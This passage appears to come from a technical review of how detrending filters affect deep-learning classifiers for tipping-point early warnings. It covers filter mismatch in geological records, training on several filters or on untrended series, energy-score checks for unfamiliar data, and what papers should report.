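Networks trained on unfiltered data would provide the best evidence for or against a misplaced threshold. Unfiltered series contain slow and fast variation and everything between, so training on them covers all the patterns that remain after filtering. Unfamiliar patterns therefore can't easily explain such a network's mistakes on filtered data. It also can't have learned traces of the Lowess filter, because its training data contained none. The toy grid predicts that the network will still miss tipping points after a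 strong filter, because the filter reduces their slow variation to below the network's threshold. If it missed many of them, while a network trained on strongly filtered data detected them in the same residuals, a misplaced threshold would be the most likely cause. Choosing a new threshold should then recover most of the missed cases.

The causes could also overlap. A lack of slow variation is part of the Lowess signature, so a network that treats this lack as normal has, in a sense, learned both the signature and a threshold. The two descriptions then predict the same results, and no grid could separate them. The tests can still distinguish that rule from dependence on the ends or on the exact shape of the filter.

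## How can the dependence be prevented, and at what cost?

The least demanding protection is to train, test and apply a classifier with the same filter, which leaves the dependence in place but makes it harmless. Bauch and Anand recommend this in their reply. They would rather use computer memory for more kinds of bifurcation and noise than for extra copies of the data processed with other filters. This priority is sensible because scientists can choose the filter, but not the noise in a lake or the kind of threshold the lake is approaching.

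### One filter throughout

Later work has largely followed this advice. The network in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* trained on series processed with the original Lowess filter, but the simulations varied in other ways. Some had white noise, in which each disturbance is independent, and others had red noise, in which neighbouring disturbances are related. The researchers also ran each simulated system five times, pushing it towards its bifurcation at a different speed each time.

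A newer classifier for geological records keeps both the original training data and the filter. In *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, Grohganz, Bury and colleagues used only the null and fold series from the 2021 library, 250,000 short and 100,000 long. Their software takes an undetrended record and applies a Lowess filter with a span of 0.2 before classifying it. They cite Dablander and Bury's letter as the reason. Building in the filter is a good safeguard because users can't pick a different one by accident.

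A span is a share of the series, so the same setting smooths a short record over fewer points. The researchers filtered the 2021 training series at their full length of 500 or 1,500 points, then blanked out parts of them to imitate shorter records. A 500-point series with 200 points left had therefore been filtered using 100 neighbours, while a real 200-point record is filtered using 40. The values in the table come from applying the Lowess transfer function to the middle of a series, without robust rounds.

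| Series | Points | Neighbours in each fit | Height left in a 100-point wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training series | 500 | 100 | 55% |
| Longest Mediterranean sediment record | 435 | 87 | 44% |
| Shortest Mediterranean sediment record | 201 | 40 | 11% |
| Record before the Eocene/Oligocene cooling | 180 | 36 | 9% |

When the classifier is applied to short records, the filter is therefore stronger than it was in training. In the toy grid from earlier, such a mismatch caused missed tipping points. The mismatch did no visible harm to the seven sediment records, since the classifier predicted a fold for all of them with probability at least 0.87. It predicted no fold before the Eocene/Oligocene cooling, but the traditional indicators had given no clear warning there either.

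A user could set the span to give 100 neighbours for any record length, so a 201-point record would need a span of 0.5. But about half the points would lie near an end, where the filter distorts the residuals. If a longer record exists, filtering it first and cutting it afterwards would match the training data better.

The length of the record also complicates one of Grohganz and colleagues' main findings. They used carbon isotopes in seabed sediment to study the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, an abrupt warming about 56 million years ago. Their classifier for long series, given all 1,397 points, put the probability of a fold at 0.99, but their classifier for short series, given only the last 500, put the probability of "no fold" at 0.87. The researchers suggest that the loss of stability may have begun long before the event, or that its causes acted too slowly for the short-series classifier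 to detect.

The filter could produce the same disagreement. A span of 0.2 covers 279 points of the full record and halves the amplitude of waves about 300 points long. If the researchers filtered the last 500 points separately, the same span covered 100 points and halved the amplitude of waves about 106 points long. Running the short classifier on the last 500 residuals of the full record would help show whether the filter mattered. The two classifiers also disagreed about a cooling 23 million years ago, but there the short one predicted the fold, so a stronger filter can't simply have hidden the signal in both cases.

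### Damage done before the filter

Matching the filter can't correct earlier changes to a record. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that observations often go through many processing steps, including calibration, averaging, interpolation, gap filling and smoothing. Each step can alter the variance and autocorrelation that early-warning methods measure.

For the records of the ancient warming, for example, Grohganz and colleagues interpolated the isotope measurements because the classifier needs evenly spaced points. They gave each new time the value of the nearest measurement, which repeats values where the new times are closer together than the measurements. If the measurements were pure noise and every value appeared twice, half of the neighbouring pairs would be identical and the other half unrelated, giving a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5. Linear interpolation, with one point added midway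 between each pair of neighbouring measurements, would give 0.67.

Lowess barely changes either figure because it removes slow variation, while these correlations are between neighbouring points. The effect is worst if measurements become sparser towards the transition, because the autocorrelation then rises as it would during critical slowing down. If the measurements become denser, interpolation can hide a real rise.

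Already smoothed records cause the same trouble. A five-point moving average gives pure noise a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8. Already detrended records are a less obvious problem, but two passes of the training filter remove more than one. A 100-point wave keeps 55% of its height after one pass and 30% after two.

Researchers can include some of this damage in the training data. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, each training series consisted of points sampled at irregular times from a longer simulation, so the network learned from uneven records. Someone studying a particular ice core could go further and give every simulation the core's gaps and interpolation. This should work well for that core, but it gives up the main attraction of the 2021 classifier, that people could apply it to new systems without retraining.

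### Training on several filters

Bauch and Anand advise against putting several filters in the training set, but their objection about memory is weaker than it appears. The 700,000 series in the 2021 library contain 550 million values, or about 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes each, so five filtered copies would need about 11 gigabytes. Researchers could also avoid the extra storage by keeping only the raw simulations and applying a randomly chosen filter each time the network receives a series. The network might still need more training, and it would have a harder problem to solve.

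The toy classifier, which measures the share of variance in waves longer than 100 points, shows why the problem is harder. The table compares the highest average share among null series (ρ = 0.5) with the lowest among series near tipping (ρ = 0.9).

| Preparations in the training set | Highest null share | Lowest share near tipping | Does one threshold separate the averages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowess, span 0.20 | 0.4% | 3.4% | Yes |
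| Lowess and Gaussian, both 0.20 | 2.0% | 3.4% | Yes, but with less room |
| Lowess, Gaussian and unfiltered | 6% | 3.4% | No |

With all three preparations, an unfiltered null series has more slow variation than a Lowess-filtered series near tipping, so no single threshold on slow variation can be right for every preparation. A network can use other features, and it could solve the problem in two very different ways.

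The network could rely on features that filters hardly change. The ideal filter described earlier lowers the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.50 to 0.47 for the null series and from 0.90 to 0.85 for the series near tipping, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them both before and after filtering. Researchers would hope for this result, but the network would make less use of the slow waves, where much of the evidence of slowing down lies.

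A network trained on several filters could still learn to recognise each filter's signature and apply a different threshold to each. It would score well on every filter in the training set but depend on filters as much as before, so a new one could still mislead it. To check for this, researchers should leave at least one filter out of training and test on it. Drawing the filter's width at random from a broad range also helps, because the network then has no short list of filters to memorise. The width must be drawn independently of the class, or the network could use the filter to predict the class.

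No published study seems to have tested this kind of training on tipping-point classifiers, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Ramos and colleagues, whose image encoder retained less information about processing after training with heavy random changes to the images. But those changes differed from the compression and resizing that the researchers then looked for, and the study doesn't show whether the result would hold for a detrending filter.

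Another way to use several filters is to give the model all the filtered versions at once. This is common in radiomics, where models make predictions from numerical features of medical scans. *The effect of preprocessing filters on predictive performance in radiomics* compares models with and without features from eight filters on seven public datasets. The extra features raised the area under the ROC curve by up to 0.08 on some datasets and lowered it by up to 0.10 on others, although the drops were not statistically significant. The paper recommends using all the filters and ideally choosing among them during training.

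A drop of 0.10 would matter a good deal if it were real, and the lack of significance doesn't rule that out. The comparison also measures the classifier's accuracy when every filter is available, not how well it tolerates a changed filter. A tipping-point classifier built this way would require each user to reproduce every filter exactly, which creates more chances for a mismatch unless the software does the filtering.

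### Leaving the trend in

A network trained on series that haven't been detrended can't learn the marks of a detrending filter. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, by Bury and several of the 2021 researchers, uses this approach for systems that change in separate steps, such as insect populations with one generation a year. The researchers divided each training series by its average absolute value but did not detrend it. One reason they give is the danger of tying a classifier to one detrending method.

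The training set had 60,000 series in six classes, five for types of bifurcation and one for null series. One network trained on stretches from the middle of the series and reached an F1 score of 0.66. Another trained on stretches that ran right up to the bifurcation and reached 0.85. On the simpler question of whether any bifurcation was coming, they scored 0.79 and 0.97. These scores can't show whether leaving out the filter helped or hurt, because the classes, simulated systems and test series all differed from those used in 2021.

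The researchers could skip detrending because they built the simulations from normal forms with extra terms and noise. In four of their five types, the steady state stays at zero until the bifurcation, so there is no trend to remove. The fold is the exception. Leaving out the noise and the extra terms, its equation is

x(t+1) = −μ + x(t) − x(t)²

with a steady state at √(−μ). In the forced series, μ rises to zero from a starting value between −0.9 and −0.1, so the steady state falls to zero from somewhere between 0.95 and 0.32.

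This gives a network two easy clues. The first is a falling level, which occurs only in the fold class. The second is a level away from zero. The training set has 10,000 forced fold series, but only about 2,000 of the 10,000 null series would have come from fold models, because the researchers picked the null series at random from the five kinds of model. If the noise is small compared with the level, a network that labels every series away from zero "fold" will be right for about five in six of them.

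A real record with an average far from zero could then look like a fold, so users would still have to subtract at least the average. The researchers did more than subtract the average when they applied the classifier to 46 recordings of beating clusters of chick heart cells. In half of these, a drug eventually made long and short gaps between beats alternate, which is a period-doubling bifurcation. The classifier predicted this type of bifurcation in 16 of those 23 recordings.

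The result held with either a Gaussian or a Lowess filter and over a range of widths, but very narrow smoothing made it harder for the classifier to identify the bifurcation. Smoothing could affect the classifier only if the classifier received the residuals, so a network trained without detrending apparently worked on residuals from two filters, which is encouraging.

The heart cells are an easy test of filter tolerance, though. Before a period doubling, successive values increasingly alternate between high and low, and ρ approaches −1 instead of 1. This concentrates the variance in the fastest waves, which a detrending filter barely changes. The ideal filter with a cut-off of 100 points removes 34% of the variance of an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9, but only 0.1% with ρ = −0.9. A fold would be a much harder test, because its warning signs are in the slow waves.

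Du Plessis and colleagues give a different reason to keep the trend. When outside conditions change quickly, a system lags behind its moving steady state, and the lag itself can carry it over a threshold. Suppose that the steady state m moves at a constant speed r and the system follows it at a restoring rate α:

dx/dt = −α(x − m)

After a while, x trails m by r/α. At a speed r of 0.01, the lag is 0.1 when the restoring rate α is 0.1 and grows to 0.5 if α falls to 0.02. A network that receives the raw series can estimate r from the slope and α from the fluctuations, and therefore the lag. Detrending removes the slope, so the network can then estimate only α. The trend is therefore part of the evidence in the rate-induced tipping that Huang and colleagues studied.

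Du Plessis and colleagues also argue in favour of detrending, because it is a form of normalisation and most training procedures normalise their data. A trend many times larger than the fluctuations can dominate the input, and scaling by the average absolute value then shrinks the fluctuations. For example, fluctuations of 0.02 around a level of 0.8 become 0.025 after scaling, whereas fluctuations of any size around zero become about 1.25.

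Leaving the trend in also brings back the problem that detrending was meant to solve, since many systems drift without tipping. The remedy is to include such systems among the null series. The discrete-time classifier paper suggests null series whose conditions wander at random, as they do in nature. Du Plessis and colleagues consider a representative set of null series crucial for any warning system whose false alarms are expensive. Building such a set is difficult because researchers must decide in advance what kinds of harmless drift occur in the real world.

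EEG researchers can keep a brain response out of the trend estimate by masking it, but tipping-point researchers can't mask slowing down, because it affects the whole record. They can instead fit the trend and the recovery rate together. Du Plessis and colleagues note that fitting a normal form to the data needs no detrending. Near a fold, for instance, the square of the restoring rate falls linearly if conditions change steadily. But the analyst must assume the type of bifurcation, which is part of what the classifier was meant to identify.

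### Flagging unfamiliar records

Researchers can try to make a classifier recognise series that differ from its training data, rather than make it tolerate every preparation. Grohganz and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Their classifier had trained only on folds and null series, so they tried to catch transcritical bifurcations, which are usually smooth.

The classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, here z₁ for a fold and z₂ for no fold. The softmax function converts these into probabilities:

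probability of a fold = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

This depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The energy score keeps their overall size:

energy score = ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂)

In the version of the score that Grohganz and colleagues use, a high value means that the series resembles something in the training data.

| z₁ and z₂ | Probability of a fold | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
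| 4 and 2 | 0.88 | 4.13 |

The softmax probabilities are the same, but with the researchers' threshold of 2.9 for short series, the energy score would flag the first series as unfamiliar.

In a test on 100 simulated transcritical series, the softmax classifier labelled 76 of them as folds. This is also evidence for Bauch and Anand's priorities, because it shows how badly a classifier can do when its training leaves out a type of bifurcation.

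The energy score did better. Grohganz and colleagues calculated it for 1,250 fold series and 1,250 transcritical series of the shorter length, and set the threshold so that the score was equally accurate on both. It was wrong for 32% of them, and for 34% in a smaller test on long series. They present this as a large reduction in misclassification, from 76%, but the 76% figure doesn't include true folds that were rejected, and this threshold rejects about 32% of them.

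How much that matters depends on how common each type of bifurcation is. The researchers regard transcritical bifurcations as relatively rare in nature. If a classifier correctly flagged 90 folds and wrongly flagged 10 transcritical series, a check with these error rates would catch about 7 of the mistakes but discard about 29 of the correct warnings.

The score also depended on noise. For both fold and transcritical bifurcations, series above the threshold were noisier on average than those below it. The researchers suggest that stronger noise makes a system explore more of its surroundings, which makes the bifurcation type easier to identify. A series could therefore score low because it has little noise, even if it resembles the training data.

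This may have happened with the ancient warming. The long classifier had been almost certain of a fold in the carbon record, but the energy score flagged both the carbon and the oxygen records as transcritical. Grohganz and colleagues mention low noise and the small number of long test series as possible reasons. Interpolation is another, since it makes a record unlike the simulations, although two interpolated records of a later warming passed the check. The score only measures how strongly the classifier responds to a series, so a user can't tell from it which explanation is right.

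The researchers prepared every series with the training filter, so their results don't show whether energy scores would detect a filter mismatch. There are reasons to expect mixed success. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images and text tended to produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, which would lower the energy score and cause the series to be flagged. But a misplaced threshold could make the signal stronger than usual. A network trained on Lowess residuals may respond to an unfiltered null series as if it were a system extremely close to tipping, and the energy score would then not flag the false alarm.

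A researcher could easily test this by passing several hundred null series through each filter and comparing the energy scores of the right and wrong answers. Until someone does, it is safer for the software to apply the training filter itself than to rely on a score to detect the wrong filter.

### What a paper should report

All of these remedies need a full description of how the data were prepared, and "Lowess, span 0.2" is not enough. In Grohganz and colleagues' geological records, that span means anywhere from 36 to about 280 neighbours per fit. They give the number of points, time range and interpolation method for each record, so a reader can work out the neighbour count. The article on discrete-time bifurcations is less clear. Its methods section describes detrending, then describes the classifier's input as "the preceding data from the time series", which could mean the raw values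 or the residuals.

A paper that trains or applies a classifier to filtered series should state:

- where the record came from, and any averaging, smoothing or gap-filling by its original suppliers
- the interpolation method, and how the spacing of the real measurements changes along the record
- the filter, its width in points, the software and version, and the number of robust rounds
- the order of filtering, cutting, padding and scaling, and whether the filter used points later than the moment of prediction
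- any difference between the training data and each test set, including the null series
- false alarms and misses for each preparation at the threshold that users will apply

Publishing the raw series and the code is better still, because others can then run preparations the original researchers didn't consider. Du Plessis and colleagues point to an existing model for this, the Earth observation framework QA4EO, which aims to make the uncertainty from each processing step visible and traceable.

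They also recommend repeating the analysis on every defensible version of a dataset and reporting how much the forecasts vary. If the probability of tipping is 0.9 with one reasonable interpolation method and 0.4 with another, readers need both numbers. The recommendation conflicts with Bauch and Anand's advice if the classifier was trained on one filter and the versions include others, because some of the variation would come from the mismatch between the training filter and the new ones. A researcher can avoid the conflict by keeping the training filter while varying the interpolation and averaging, and by retraining the network for each alternative filter.
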